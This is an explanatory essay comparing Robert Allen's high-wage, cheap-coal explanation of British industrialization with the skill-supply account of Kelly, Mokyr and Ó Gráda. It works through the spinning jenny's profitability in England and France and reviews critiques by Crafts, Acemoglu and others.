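# Factor prices versus skill supply as explanations of why industrialization began in Britain

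## What has to be explained, and what are the two explanations?

The term "Industrial Revolution" usually refers to the spread of machinery, factories and coal-burning industry through Britain between about 1760 and 1830. Cotton spinning moved from cottages to mills, ironmakers switched from charcoal to coal, and steam engines took over some of the work previously done by water, wind and muscle. France, Germany and Belgium did not catch up until the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

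Economic historians have argued for generations over why industrialization began in Britain. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made machines profitable in Britain before they were profitable anywhere else. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda attribute Britain's lead to its skilled workers, especially the metalworkers, clockmakers and toolmakers who could build and maintain complicated machines.

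### What changed

British industrialization was slower than the word "revolution" suggests. In *Industrialization*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2014) estimates that British output grew by less than 2 per cent a year until the second quarter of the nineteenth century. Even then, total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour, capital and land combined, was rising by only 0.7 per cent a year. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of the workforce in 1851, and British industry drew more power from water than from steam until about 1830.

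Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, take the record much further back by comparing English real wages with population from 1250 onward. Between 1300 and 1450, a time of repeated plagues, the population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which implies that productivity had not grown over that period. After that, wages were higher than the earlier relation between wages and population would predict. On these estimates, productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

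*Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2021) likewise finds a gradual acceleration. But the growth continued, and between 1750 and 1880 Britain's share of world industrial production rose from 1.9 to 22.9 per cent, while China's fell from 32.8 to 12.5 per cent. If a takeoff means a lasting rise in the rate of economic growth, Britain had one, though it was slow.

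### The machines

Cotton becomes yarn when someone draws out the fibres and twists them. A woman at a spinning wheel did this one thread at a time. Allen (2018) estimates in *Spinning their Wheels* that a good spinner working a full day made about a pound of coarse yarn, a figure that the historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, was a hand-powered wooden frame with a row of spindles that let one worker spin many threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew out the cotton between pairs of metal rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before. A waterwheel powered it. Samuel Crompton experimented for at least six years to develop his mule (1779), which combined rollers like Arkwright's with a moving carriage like the jenny's. The mule became the most widely used machine in nineteenth-century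 cotton spinning. Men operated it, whereas women had worked the wheel and the jenny.

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, and a squirt of cold water condensed it, leaving a vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, which raised the pump rod at the other end of a beam. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot and the engine burned less coal. His later engines could also turn a shaft to drive machinery.

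Ironmaking changed in two steps. Ironmakers had smelted ore with charcoal, made from wood, but in 1709 Abraham Darby smelted it with coke, which is coal baked to drive off its impurities. Blast furnaces produce pig iron, however, which is too brittle to hammer into shape. In the mid-1780s, Henry Cort's puddling process melted pig iron in a furnace that kept the metal apart from the burning coal, while a workman stirred it until most of the carbon had burned off. This produced wrought iron, which rollers could press into bars.

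These dates are spread over most of a century. Darby's and Newcomen's inventions came two generations before the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution, and Crafts estimates that steam did not contribute most to British productivity until the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

### Why Britain, why then, and why it lasted

Much confusion comes from treating several questions as one. Mokyr (2021), in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, sorts explanations by whether they address why industrialization began in the eighteenth century, why in Britain, or why in Europe. The question about Europe matters less to the dispute with Allen, since both sides mostly compare Britain with its neighbours. A fourth question, why growth continued once it had begun, matters more.

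Explaining why industrialization began in Britain requires comparing countries at the same date. A cause that Britain shared with France or the Netherlands cannot explain why Britain was first, however important it was. Mokyr points out that Britain was not the largest, richest or best-educated country in Europe, and that other nations also had colonies and an Atlantic trade.

Explaining why industrialization began in the eighteenth century means comparing Britain with its own past, and Crafts is less confident here. Britain had long had secure property, commercial farming, coal and a skilled workforce, and none of these changed much just before the Industrial Revolution. Crafts suggests that such an environment may have offered a small chance of a key invention in any one year but a large chance over the long run. A 1 per cent chance each year, for instance, gives a 63 per cent chance over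 a century, though nobody could have predicted the decade. Allen (2015), in *The high wage economy and the industrial revolution*, tries to explain the timing more precisely, arguing that women's wages rose around 1700 and made spinning machinery much more profitable than before. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity had already been growing for a century, which complicates any explanation of this kind.

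An explanation must also account for why growth persisted. Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel economics prize for work on this question, and the popular background paper to the award, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), sets out the reasoning. Heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press had no noticeable effect on long-run growth in England or Sweden. People knew that a technique worked without knowing why, so one invention seldom led to another. Growth became self-sustaining once practical instructions and systematic knowledge of nature began to improve each other.

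Mokyr holds that science does little or nothing to explain why Britain led, because science was a multinational effort. He also holds that industrialization would have died out without the growing flow of science into industry in the nineteenth century. These claims are consistent because the first is about why Britain led and the second is about why growth continued. The same distinction applies to the background paper's statement that sustained growth came first to Britain because Britain had many skilled artisans and engineers. Their skills may well explain why growth came to Britain first, but they are a much weaker explanation of why it was sustained.

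### From idea to working machine

A new technique also passes through stages, and a cause that strongly affects one stage may have little effect on another. Invention, in the narrow sense, is having the idea. Development turns the idea into something that works reliably at an acceptable cost. Adoption is the decision of a mill owner or a mining company to buy it. The people who build and use the machine then continue to improve it over a long period.

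The steam engine went through all of these stages. Allen (2010) traces the science behind it from Galileo, who first suspected that the atmosphere had weight, to Denis Papin, who in 1675 filled a cylinder with steam and condensed it to make a vacuum. This was the idea stage, and it drew on the work of Italian and German scientists. Newcomen then developed the engine in England. Coal mines adopted it because they needed draining and had waste coal to burn. Over more than a century, improvements cut the coal that pumping engines used from 44 pounds per horsepower-hour in 1727 to 3 pounds in 1847. Many other ideas, including Leonardo da Vinci's machines, never got beyond the first stage.

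Prices affect adoption most directly, because a buyer compares the cost of a machine with what it saves. They also affect development, since few people will spend years perfecting a machine that nobody will buy. Mechanics are needed to develop a machine, and later to install, repair and improve it. The two explanations therefore conflict over development, but the terms used in the debate make the conflict look greater than it is.

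Allen and Mokyr both distinguish "macro-inventions", the great breakthroughs, from "micro-inventions", the smaller steps that follow. Allen says that macro-inventions respond to prices, while micro-inventions save every input alike. Mokyr says that macro-inventions have little to do with economic forces, but that micro-inventions respond to them. *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2010), a review of both men's books, shows that much of this apparent contradiction arises because they define the terms differently. Allen counts the idea and its development together as the macro-invention, and only later improvements as micro-inventions. Mokyr counts the idea alone as the macro-invention and includes its development among the micro-inventions.

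If we treat development as a separate category, economic incentives shaped it in both explanations. The explanations still differ on what chiefly made it succeed, and Crafts takes this to be the real difference between them. This dispute is narrower than the apparent one and easier to test.

### The factor-price account

Factor prices are the prices of the inputs to production, here chiefly labour, capital goods and energy. In eighteenth-century Britain, labour was expensive relative to the other two, so a labour-saving machine could cover its cost there and lose money in France. By the counts that Allen cites, Britain had over 20,000 spinning jennies in 1787 and France had 900 in 1790. Inventors had reason to develop the machines in Britain because they would sell there. In Allen's words, the Industrial Revolution was British "because it paid to invent it there". Engineers then improved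 the machines until they used so little of every input that they were profitable in low-wage countries too, and Britain's advantage disappeared.

An employer cares less about the wage than about unit labour cost, which is the wage divided by output per worker. A spinner who earns twice as much and spins twice as much costs no more per pound of yarn, so the employer has no extra reason to buy a machine. High wages therefore support Allen's argument only to the extent that they raised unit labour cost.

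Allen does not claim that factor prices were enough. Wages had also been high in the late Middle Ages, and no Industrial Revolution followed. He grants that the supply of inventors may explain why it happened in 1800 and not in 1400. In the intervening period, the share of English adults who could sign their names rose from 6 per cent in 1500 to 53 per cent in 1800, and seventeenth-century physics made the steam engine conceivable. He also gives mechanics a part, noting that Arkwright hired clockmakers over five years to design the gearing of the water frame. But he regards the clockmakers as a product of prosperity, since a high-wage country bought many watches, and he doubts that the British were more skilled than their neighbours across the Channel.

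### The skill account

The other view is that ideas were common in Europe, but people who could make them work were scarce outside Britain. Mokyr observes that Britain took chlorine bleaching, soda-making and food canning from the Continent and turned them into businesses. He guesses that the decisive group, highly skilled artisans such as millwrights, instrument-makers and founders who had learned through apprenticeship, made up about 2 per cent of the labour force. Much of what they knew was tacit skill, which comes with practice and which written instructions do not fully convey. The French academician Mignot de Montigny said in 1752 that "the arts never pass in written form from one nation to another".

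Kelly and colleagues describe workmanship, materials and tools as complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the others. Better steel made better files and lathes, and with these a good mechanic could cut machine parts that a less well-equipped one could not. A town could make little use of a drawing of a water frame if nobody there could make its rollers.

Proponents of the skill account make concessions too. Kelly and colleagues accept that the jenny was a simple device that any competent local carpenter could build, so their case must rest on the water frame, the mule, Watt's engine and what came after. They describe the Industrial Revolution as a long process that depended on the accidents of history, and refuse to reduce it to a formula about skill and wages. Mokyr allows that demand helped to create the mechanics, because Britain had a large middle class that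 bought clocks, instruments and good cutlery. He and Allen describe much the same watch trade, but Allen treats it as an effect of high wages, while Mokyr treats it as the training ground for the mechanics he considers important.

Mokyr's emphasis has also changed. His 2009 book gave the leading role to the Enlightenment, with its faith in experiment and useful knowledge, but Crafts complained in a review that the Enlightenment's influence was hard to measure. The later work emphasizes the mechanics, who can at least be counted.

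Crafts concluded that the two explanations were not mutually exclusive and might one day look complementary, since prices made innovation profitable and Britain had people able to respond. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the prices or the people were scarce elsewhere. The answer matters for AI because AI skill can be copied. Once one system has a skill, each further worker costs only the computing power to run it. If such skill became abundant almost at once, that might be enough to start a new takeoff, or growth might still depend on prices that made new machines worth building.

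## How can high wages and cheap coal cause a machine to be invented?

In Allen's account, high wages and cheap coal influenced inventors through the people who would use their machines.

### When a machine pays its user

A machine saves labour, but the owner has to pay for the machine and for any fuel it burns. The yearly cost of owning it is roughly its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which it wears out. The owner gains when

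*daily wage × days of labour saved in a year > yearly cost of the machine + yearly cost of its fuel.*

Suppose a hand-powered spinning machine, which burns no fuel, costs £3 a year and cuts the time needed to spin a certain amount of yarn from 180 days on a wheel to 60. These numbers are made up, although Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, judges that the jenny typically tripled a spinner's output. The machine saves 120 days of work, so with 240 pence to the pound, it breaks even at a wage of 6 pence a day. An employer who pays 8 pence saves £4 in wages and gains £1 a year, while one who pays 5 pence saves only £2.50 and loses £0.50.

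Only the ratio of wages to machine prices matters. If both doubled, the break-even point would double too and nobody's decision would change. Allen estimates that this ratio was much the same in England and France around 1600, but as much as two and a half times higher in England by the eighteenth century.

This reasoning applies only to machines that change the mix of inputs. An invention that cut every input by a tenth would cut costs by a tenth in every country, so the French would have wanted it as much as the British. The jenny changed the mix. A spinning wheel rarely cost more than a shilling, while a jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings. One woman operated either, so the jenny raised the value of equipment per worker about seventyfold.

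Allen gives other examples of prices shaping a design. The Lombe brothers built a silk mill in Derby in 1715–19 and drove it with a waterwheel. The Tsukiji silk mill in Japan had European-style machinery around 1870, but a man turned it with a crank. English potters lit a coal fire at the bottom of the kiln and let the heat escape through a hole in the top. Chinese potters paid far more for fuel, so they built kilns with several chambers and drew the hot air through each in turn, which took more capital and labour.

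Nearly all economists would agree that prices affect which existing techniques a business chooses, but it is harder to show that prices also affect which techniques are invented.

### When it pays to develop the machine

Somebody has to pay for development before anyone can use the machine, and the bill is the same whether ten people buy it or ten thousand. Call this fixed cost F. If N people will use the machine and each gains π over the period in question, development is worthwhile when

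*N × π > F.*

Allen makes the same comparison for cotton, multiplying the profit on each pound of yarn by the number of pounds spun. He estimates the jenny cost at most £500 to develop. One of Arkwright's backers claimed in 1774 that the water frame had cost £13,000. Lewis Paul and John Wyatt, who tried to spin with rollers in the 1740s, reportedly spent £50,000 to £60,000 and failed.

In the example above, the machine gained its user £1 a year at a wage of 8 pence. If the inventor can collect all of this for five years, he earns £5 per user, ignoring interest. To make a profit, he needs more than 100 users if the machine costs £500 to develop, more than 2,600 if it costs £13,000, and more than 10,000 if it costs £50,000. At a wage of 7 pence, which is one-eighth lower, the yearly gain halves to 50p and he needs twice as many users. At 5 pence the machine doesn't save its user any money,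 so no number of users would cover the cost of developing it.

Profits are this sensitive to wages only when a machine is close to breaking even. Allen holds that the great inventions at first barely covered their costs, even in Britain. This claim is hard to reconcile with his own estimate that the jenny returned 38 per cent a year there.

The number of users can matter as much as the wage. The Dutch Republic also had high wages, but it had no cotton industry, so a spinning machine would have had no users there. Belgium had coal, but Allen thinks its coal industry was too small to justify developing a steam engine. American wages were about 50 per cent above English ones, but a jenny cost nearly twice as much there. By Crafts's calculation, it would have returned about 30 per cent a year in Philadelphia, less than in England but about twice the 15 per cent that Allen takes as the minimum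 a buyer would accept. Nobody invented it there, and Crafts suggests that the American market may have been too small or that America may have lacked the skills. He calls for measuring market size separately from factor prices. Until someone does that, Britain's large cotton industry is a rival explanation for some of what Allen attributes to high wages.

Another difficulty is that inventors often failed to collect the profits from their inventions. Robert Peel, a farmer and textile merchant, supported Hargreaves while he worked on the jenny. Hargreaves later took out a patent, but his attorney advised him that he would lose in court because he had already sold jennies. Crompton never patented the mule. Allen replies that inventors cared whether their machines were useful even when they did not expect to get rich, and that a machine nobody could use profitably was pointless whatever the inventor's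 motive. This is reasonable, but it means the condition predicts fairly well which machines people would bother to perfect and less well how much effort they would put in, since that depended on what they expected to receive themselves.

The condition also does not require the inventor to live where the users are. A Frenchman could have developed a spinning machine for the Lancashire market. Some Continental inventors did take their work to Britain, including Aimé Argand, a Swiss who tried to sell his oil lamp there in the 1780s after failing in Paris. To explain why the machines were invented in Britain as well as bought there, Allen must also assume that a machine was easier to develop near its users. That seems likely for machines that needed years of adjustment in the workshop, but good local mechanics would also have been most useful for those machines.

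### How machines came to pay in low-wage countries

Allen's explanation comes from a debate about America. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because American labour was scarce and expensive. The American entrepreneur, he wrote, had a "greater inducement than his British counterpart to replace labour by machines". Allen calls eighteenth-century Britain "the prequel" to this story.

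Habakkuk's argument does not explain why American technology went on improving. Expensive labour gives a business a reason to choose a more mechanized technique from those available, but that is a one-off change. The economist Paul David proposed in 1975 that businesses learn mainly about the technique they are using. Those that choose machines therefore find ways to improve them, while those that choose hand methods learn little that would help them to mechanize. David assumed that this learning is neutral, meaning that it saves labour and capital in equal proportion. The economy as a whole still moves towards mechanization, because the machines get better and the hand methods hardly change.

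The spinning example shows how this could lead producers abroad to adopt a machine. The table gives the cost of the same amount of yarn at a high and a low wage, assuming that machines cost the same in both places.

| Method | Cost at 8 pence a day | Cost at 5 pence a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel: 180 days | £6.00 | £3.75 |
| First machine: 60 days and £3 of equipment | £5.00 | £4.25 |
| Improved machine: 48 days and £2.40 of equipment | £4.00 | £3.40 |

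The first machine is profitable only at the high wage. Its users improve it, and once they have cut both inputs by an eighth, it costs less to use than the wheel at the low wage too. Allen calls this the tipping point. Foreigners, who had good reason to ignore the earlier versions, then adopt the latest one straight away. Allen uses this to reject the old charge that French businessmen were timid or French engineers too theoretical.

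Crafts doubts that the improvements were neutral. He notes that David offered little evidence for this assumption and that Allen's own cases give it mixed support. Coke smelting fits the assumption, but improvements in cotton continued to save mainly labour, and those in steam engines saved coal.

Even if this criticism is right, there is still a tipping point, but it comes later. If improvements to the machine in the table saved only labour, they would have to cut the labour it needs from 60 days to fewer than 36 before it was profitable at a wage of 5 pence a day. That is a reduction of more than 40 per cent, whereas an eighth was enough before. Allen's account is therefore compatible with a long delay before cotton machinery spread abroad. The steam engine is harder to reconcile with any theory in which inventors concentrate on saving the most expensive input, because British engineers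 worked for a century to save coal, which was cheap in Britain.

### Do firms try to save the dearer input?

The idea that high wages encourage labour-saving inventions goes back to John Hicks, who wrote in 1932 that a change in relative prices "is itself a spur to invention", especially to inventions that use less of whatever has become more expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. In 1960 W. E. G. Salter objected that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and has no reason to care whether it saves on wages or on another input, such as coal. Mokyr uses Salter's objection against Allen.

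Salter's objection weakens Allen's account less than Mokyr suggests. The account requires a machine that saves labour and uses capital to be profitable in one country and unprofitable in another, which follows from simple arithmetic. It does not require inventors to prefer saving labour to saving coal. The objection does count against the stronger claim that high wages led people to look for labour-saving ideas.

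Even that claim can be defended under some conditions, which Daron Acemoglu (2002) tries to identify in *Directed Technical Change*. The paper describes two opposing effects. The price effect encourages inventions that make the scarce input more productive, because goods made with it sell for more, while the market-size effect encourages inventions that make the abundant input more productive, because more people will use them. The balance depends on how easily one input can replace the other (the elasticity of substitution). When replacement is difficult, scarcity raises prices sharply and the price effect is stronger.

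The market-size effect complicates the usual reading of Allen, because it can lead inventors to develop technology that uses whatever a country has most of. Allen accepts that as more raw cotton reached England, a better way of spinning it became more valuable, and he cites the jenny as an illustration of Acemoglu's theory.

Those two forces concern which input an invention helps. Whether expensive labour produces more technological progress overall is a separate matter, and Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, gives a precise answer. Let G(L, Z, θ) be output, where L is the amount of labour, Z stands for all other inputs and θ is the level of technology. Technology is "strongly labour-saving" when

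*∂²G/∂L∂θ < 0.*

In words, better technology reduces the extra output that one more worker adds, even though it raises total output. Suppose ten workers with hand tools make 100 pounds of yarn a week and eleven make 108. With machines, ten make 130 and eleven make 134. The eleventh worker adds 8 pounds without the machines but only 4 with them. The machines therefore add 30 pounds when there are ten workers and 26 when there are eleven. If they cost the equivalent of 28 pounds of yarn a week, they are worth having only when labour is scarcer, with ten workers rather than eleven.

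Acemoglu's proof generalizes this. A supplier keeps improving a technology until a further improvement would be worth less than it costs. If the technology is strongly labour-saving, further improvements become more valuable when workers become scarcer, so the supplier makes more of them. If the technology is strongly labour-complementary, scarcer labour slows progress, because improvements would make workers more productive and there are fewer workers to use them.

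Most standard growth models assume the complementary case, in which new technology raises the value of an extra worker and Habakkuk and Allen would be wrong. Acemoglu adds that the long rise in wages since industrialization makes this case look more plausible in general. He also shows that rising wages are compatible with labour-saving technology, since past inventions may have raised wages while the newest one reduces the value of an extra worker. He thinks technology may well have been strongly labour-saving in Britain in the late eighteenth century but may no longer be so.

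The jenny tripled a spinner's output, but that does not make it strongly labour-saving. A machine is strongly labour-saving if it reduces the output that one more worker would add, and average output can rise whether or not this happens. British labour was also expensive without being scarce in Acemoglu's sense, since the population was growing and Allen attributes high wages to a trade boom that raised the demand for workers. The theory applies better to a single industry. A Lancashire cotton merchant had to match what spinners could earn elsewhere, and under certain conditions a wage fixed from outside has the same effect in Acemoglu's model as a smaller workforce.

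Acemoglu also distinguishes a change of technique from an advance. If every firm picks the technique that suits it and learns nothing useful to others, expensive labour leads to different machines but not to better technology. The same machines would have reduced net output in a country with cheaper labour. Expensive labour can cause an advance only where something else holds technology back, such as when firms ignore the benefit that others get from their discoveries. Allen's account therefore depends heavily on the learning David describes, because the first jennies would have made France poorer, and it was the later improvements, which anyone could copy, that made French spinning cheaper.

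### What inventors claimed to be saving

If high wages guided British inventors, one might expect their patents to mention saving labour. Mokyr cites Christine MacLeod's *Inventing the Industrial Revolution* (1988), a study of the English patent system between 1660 and 1800, for the finding that only about 21 per cent of inventions were meant to save labour, even at the end of the eighteenth century. He takes this as evidence that British technology had no general labour-saving bias.

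The figure counts against the idea that most British inventors were responding to high wages, but it is weaker evidence about the machines that Allen discusses. A count of patents gives a minor gadget the same weight as the water frame, and it leaves out the mule. Patentees also had reasons to keep quiet about saving labour. Mobs destroyed Hargreaves's jennies more than once, and an inventor who wanted official favour would not have wanted to boast of putting people out of work. A mill owner who bought a machine because it made more yarn was saving labour per pound of yarn, whatever purpose the patentee gave.

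Allen's claim is also a comparison between countries, so it cannot be tested with English patents alone. A share of 21 per cent would support his claim if the French share was 5 per cent and count against it if the French share was 30. Crafts adds that if each small improvement in David's learning process saves labour and capital equally, there is no reason for patents to mention labour in particular, even in an economy that is mechanizing fast.

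Crafts suggests looking instead at how national income was divided between workers and owners. Real wages stagnated during the Industrial Revolution while the share of profits rose, and Allen has built a model of the British economy that roughly reproduces both. In the model, improvements in technology have the same effect as adding workers, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is only 0.2, so neither can easily replace the other.

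These assumptions imply that technology was strongly labour-saving. In standard production theory, when technology raises the effectiveness of labour by 1 per cent, the output added by an extra worker changes by 1 − s/σ per cent, where s is the share of income that goes to other inputs and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If s is 0.4 and σ is 0.2, that output falls by 1 per cent, because more effective workers soon run short of equipment. This gives Allen some support, but the model assumes the low elasticity, and other assumptions might fit the same facts.

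### Did prices affect the amount of invention or only its direction?

The most important of Mokyr's three objections is that relative prices may determine which kinds of machine people try to invent without affecting how much they invent. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, accept that high wages may have pushed inventors towards saving labour. But they doubt that wages can explain what they call the "engine of growth", the expanding body of useful knowledge and people's easier access to it. They also list progress in brewing, paper, glass, mining, shipbuilding and vaccination, much of which had no obvious connection with wages.

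The Chinese kilns illustrate their point. Expensive fuel gave Chinese potters a reason to invent ways of saving it, just as expensive labour gave British spinners a reason to save labour. Every country has some relatively expensive input, so some inventions should be profitable in every country. Crafts's calculations raise a similar problem about timing, since they imply that the jenny would have been profitable in England a century before Hargreaves built it.

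Allen's best reply is that some directions of invention allow more improvement than others. The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta, following David, suggest that learning was much faster with mechanized techniques than with labour-intensive ones. There may have been a limit to how much anyone could improve a spinning wheel, whereas a machine with rollers and gears could keep getting faster for a century. If so, prices influenced the amount of invention by influencing its direction. British businesses mechanized because labour was expensive, and happened to choose the technology with the most room for improvement. This is plausible in hindsight, but it makes Britain's success partly a matter of luck, and Crafts thinks that economists still know too little about how such learning worked.

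Skill enters the same calculation mostly through F, because good mechanics make development cheaper and more likely to succeed. If British mechanics could perfect a machine for £500 and French mechanics needed £2,000, an inventor earning £5 per user would need 100 customers in Britain and 400 in France to recover the cost. But cheaper development does not help if users would lose money on the machine. In the 1780s the French government sponsored an ironworks in Burgundy with four coke-fired blast furnaces, plenty of capital and experienced English engineers. It failed commercially, and Allen, writing for VoxEU, blames the price of coal. Philadelphia may have been the opposite case, a place where the jenny would have paid its users well but nobody was in a position to develop it.

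## Did the spinning jenny pay only in Britain?

French spinners could have had the jenny almost as soon as English ones. John Holker, an English Jacobite who had fled to France and become the government's inspector general of foreign manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire in 1771 to get one. Workmen in Normandy copied it and officials promoted it, but women who spun at home never took it up. Allen reports that France had about 900 jennies in 1790, almost all of them in workshops that received state aid. Britain had over 20,000 by 1788.

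The British cotton industry was larger, but not by enough to explain this difference. Britain imported 18 million pounds of raw cotton in 1786 and France 11 million, so Britain had about 14 times as many jennies per pound of cotton. The British count may be too high, since it comes from Patrick Colquhoun, a merchant lobbying for some of the cotton manufacturers, and Arkwright had put the number at about 8,000 in 1784. Even 8,000 would leave a wide gap, and ignorance cannot explain the gap because the French knew about the machine. This is consistent with Allen's explanation that the jenny was a poor investment in France.

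### Allen's calculation

The buyer in Allen's calculation is a woman who spins part-time at home for a merchant, who pays her by the amount of yarn. The first formula gives the labour that a jenny would save her in a year:

*ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P).*

Y is the number of days a year she spins, D is the share of a full day she spends spinning on those days, and P is her hourly output on the jenny divided by her hourly output on the wheel. Allen assumes that she spins on 250 days a year at 40 per cent of a full day, or 100 full days a year. If the jenny triples her output, she can make the same yarn in 33⅓ days, so ΔL is 66⅔ days.

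The second formula compares this saving with the price of the machine:

*J = Σ (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 1, 2, …, n.*

J is the price of the jenny, w the daily wage, m the yearly cost of upkeep and n the number of years the machine lasts. The unknown is the rate of return r, the interest rate at which the total present value of the future savings equals the jenny's price. Buying the jenny is worthwhile if r is above Allen's minimum of 15 per cent, which he bases partly on a writer in 1808 who gave that as the usual return in many trades.

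Allen had to collect the other numbers from scattered sources. The only prices he found were for workshop jennies with 60 to 80 spindles, which cost 140 shillings in England and 280 livres in France. He halved them to estimate the price of the smaller cottage jenny, which had 24 spindles. The wages come from Arthur Young, an English writer on farming who recorded what wool spinners earned in both countries in the late 1780s. The figure of 40 per cent is based mainly on Sir Frederick Eden, who surveyed the English poor in the 1790s. Eden wrote that a healthy woman without a family could spin a pound a day, while a woman with a family managed two and a half pounds a week.

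Allen estimated the gain in output by comparing earnings. Around 1780, a full-time spinner could earn up to 10 shillings a week on a 24-spindle jenny, and between 3 and 5 shillings at a wheel. Nobody recorded the jenny's upkeep costs, so Allen assumed they were 10 per cent of the purchase price, the rate for the Ambar Charkha, a hand-operated machine with four spindles that Indian planners promoted in the 1950s. He also assumed that the jenny had the same ten-year life.

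| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence (70 shillings) | 2,800 sous (140 livres) |
| Daily wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Value of 66⅔ days saved | 417 pence a year | 600 sous a year |
| Upkeep | 84 pence a year | 280 sous a year |
| Net saving | 333 pence a year | 320 sous a year |
| Time to recover the price | 2.5 years | 8.75 years |
| Rate of return | 38 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

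An Englishwoman who bought a jenny would recover her money in two and a half years and then profit for more than seven years, while a Frenchwoman would recover hers only when the jenny had little more than a year of use left.

For India, Allen calculates a return of −5.2 per cent, so the savings would never have covered the jenny's price. This figure is much less reliable, because he had no Indian price for a jenny and estimated one from the general cost of capital goods. He also assumed that women earned half of what male labourers did. He suggests that low wages may also explain why the Chinese stopped using a hemp-spinning machine invented in the thirteenth century.

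### Dear labour or cheap machines?

Because upkeep is a fixed share of the price, we can divide both sides of the second formula by J:

*1 = Σ (ΔL ÷ (J/w) − 0.1) / (1 + r)ᵗ.*

If a jenny saves women the same number of days in both countries, only J/w, its price in days' wages, can differ. A jenny cost about 134 days' wages in England and 311 in France. Under Allen's other assumptions, the return reaches 15 per cent when the price is about 223 days' wages, so a jenny was worth buying wherever it cost less.

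Crafts repeated the calculation with English, French and American wages and prices in various combinations.

| Jenny price and wage | Price in days' wages | Rate of return (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Both English | 134 | 38 |
| Both from Philadelphia | 160 | 29.5 |
| English jenny, French wage | 180 | 24 |
| French jenny, English wage | 232 | 13.5 |
| Both French | 311 | 2.5 |

Even at French wages, buying a jenny at the English price would have been profitable. Crafts therefore rejects the claim that low wages kept the jenny out of France. In his figures, the English wage was about a third higher than the French one, but a jenny cost nearly three-quarters more in France than in England, so the price of the machine explains more of the difference in profitability than wages do.

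This does not refute the factor-price account, which always included cheap capital goods. But it makes expensive labour less important than the usual summary of Allen suggests, and it raises the question of why French jennies were so expensive. Materials may have cost more, and French makers may have had less practice. If they did have less practice, the skill account explains part of what looks like a price effect, since more or better mechanics would lower J. But the jenny is not a promising case for this argument, because Kelly and colleagues themselves accept that any competent carpenter could build one.

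The French price is also the weakest number in the calculation. It depends on a figure for large workshop machines and on Allen's guess that a cottage jenny cost half as much, which may be too high. In the 1770s the overseers of the poor at Worsley and Swinton in Lancashire paid 34 shillings for one jenny and 36 for another, both probably of cottage size. Each price is about half the 70 shillings Allen uses for England. If his French price is too high by the same proportion, a jenny would have cost a Frenchwoman about 156 days' wages and returned about 30 per cent.

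### How many hours would she use it?

Allen tested his result by assuming that the jenny doubled, tripled or quadrupled output and that the woman spun for 30, 40 or 50 per cent of a full day. The return ranged from 12 to 59 per cent in England and from −22 to 15 per cent in France. The English return fell below the 15 per cent threshold only under the least favourable assumptions, and the French return reached it only under the most favourable. His conclusion is solid within this range of assumptions.

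Crafts assumed a working time slightly outside the range. If a spinner used the jenny for half the day on 300 days a year, she would save 100 days of labour instead of 66⅔, and the French return would rise to 18 per cent. Allen has some evidence that spinners worked short hours. Village women stopped spinning for the harvest, and Indian women in the twentieth century spun for only four to six hours a day. But households varied, and some French families probably used a jenny for as long as Crafts supposes.

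The same formula gives a still higher return for a workshop. At Allen's French prices, a jenny used for 250 full days a year would save about 167 days of labour and return about 42 per cent, before the costs of a building and a supervisor. French prices therefore made the jenny unprofitable only for people who used it part-time. Allen deliberately concentrates on these people because he wants to explain the first step, and cottage spinners bought the first English jennies. That focus is reasonable for England, but it does not explain why French merchants did not set up many more workshops of their own, when they could see by the 1780s that large workshop jennies were replacing small ones in Lancashire.

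### What if she went on spinning?

Allen's first formula assumes that a woman spins no more yarn with a jenny than with a wheel. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object that she would then work the machine for 33 days and leave it idle for the rest of the year. She could surely have hired another spinner or rented the jenny out. They add that Allen himself wrote that women bought jennies to produce and earn more.

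They assume instead that she goes on spinning for 100 days and makes three times as much yarn. They value the yarn at the lowest price that would have kept wheel spinners in business, which is the wage for the time it took to spin it on a wheel. Her 100 days on the jenny produce yarn worth 300 days' wages, so she gains 200 days' wages a year, compared with 66⅔ in Allen's calculation. In France, this gain is worth 1,800 sous a year, minus 280 for upkeep, on a machine that cost 2,800.

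| Gain in output | Share of full day | England, same yarn | France, same yarn | England, same hours | France, same hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 12.3% | −21.7% | 44.6% | 6.8% |
| 2 times | 40% | 24.0% | −8.2% | 63.9% | 17.9% |
| 3 times | 40% | 38.0% | 2.5% | 138.8% | 53.5% |
| 4 times | 50% | 59.2% | 15.3% | 269.0% | 110.2% |

Under the central assumptions, the French return rises from 2.5 to 53.5 per cent. Of the combinations Allen tried, only a doubling of output at 30 per cent of a full day still leaves a French jenny below the threshold. Gragnolati and colleagues conclude that the relative prices of labour and capital cannot explain why the jenny spread in England and not in France.

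The assumed yarn price would be too high for an English spinner who bought a jenny late, because yarn became cheaper as jennies spread. The assumption is fair for France, where most women still used spinning wheels.

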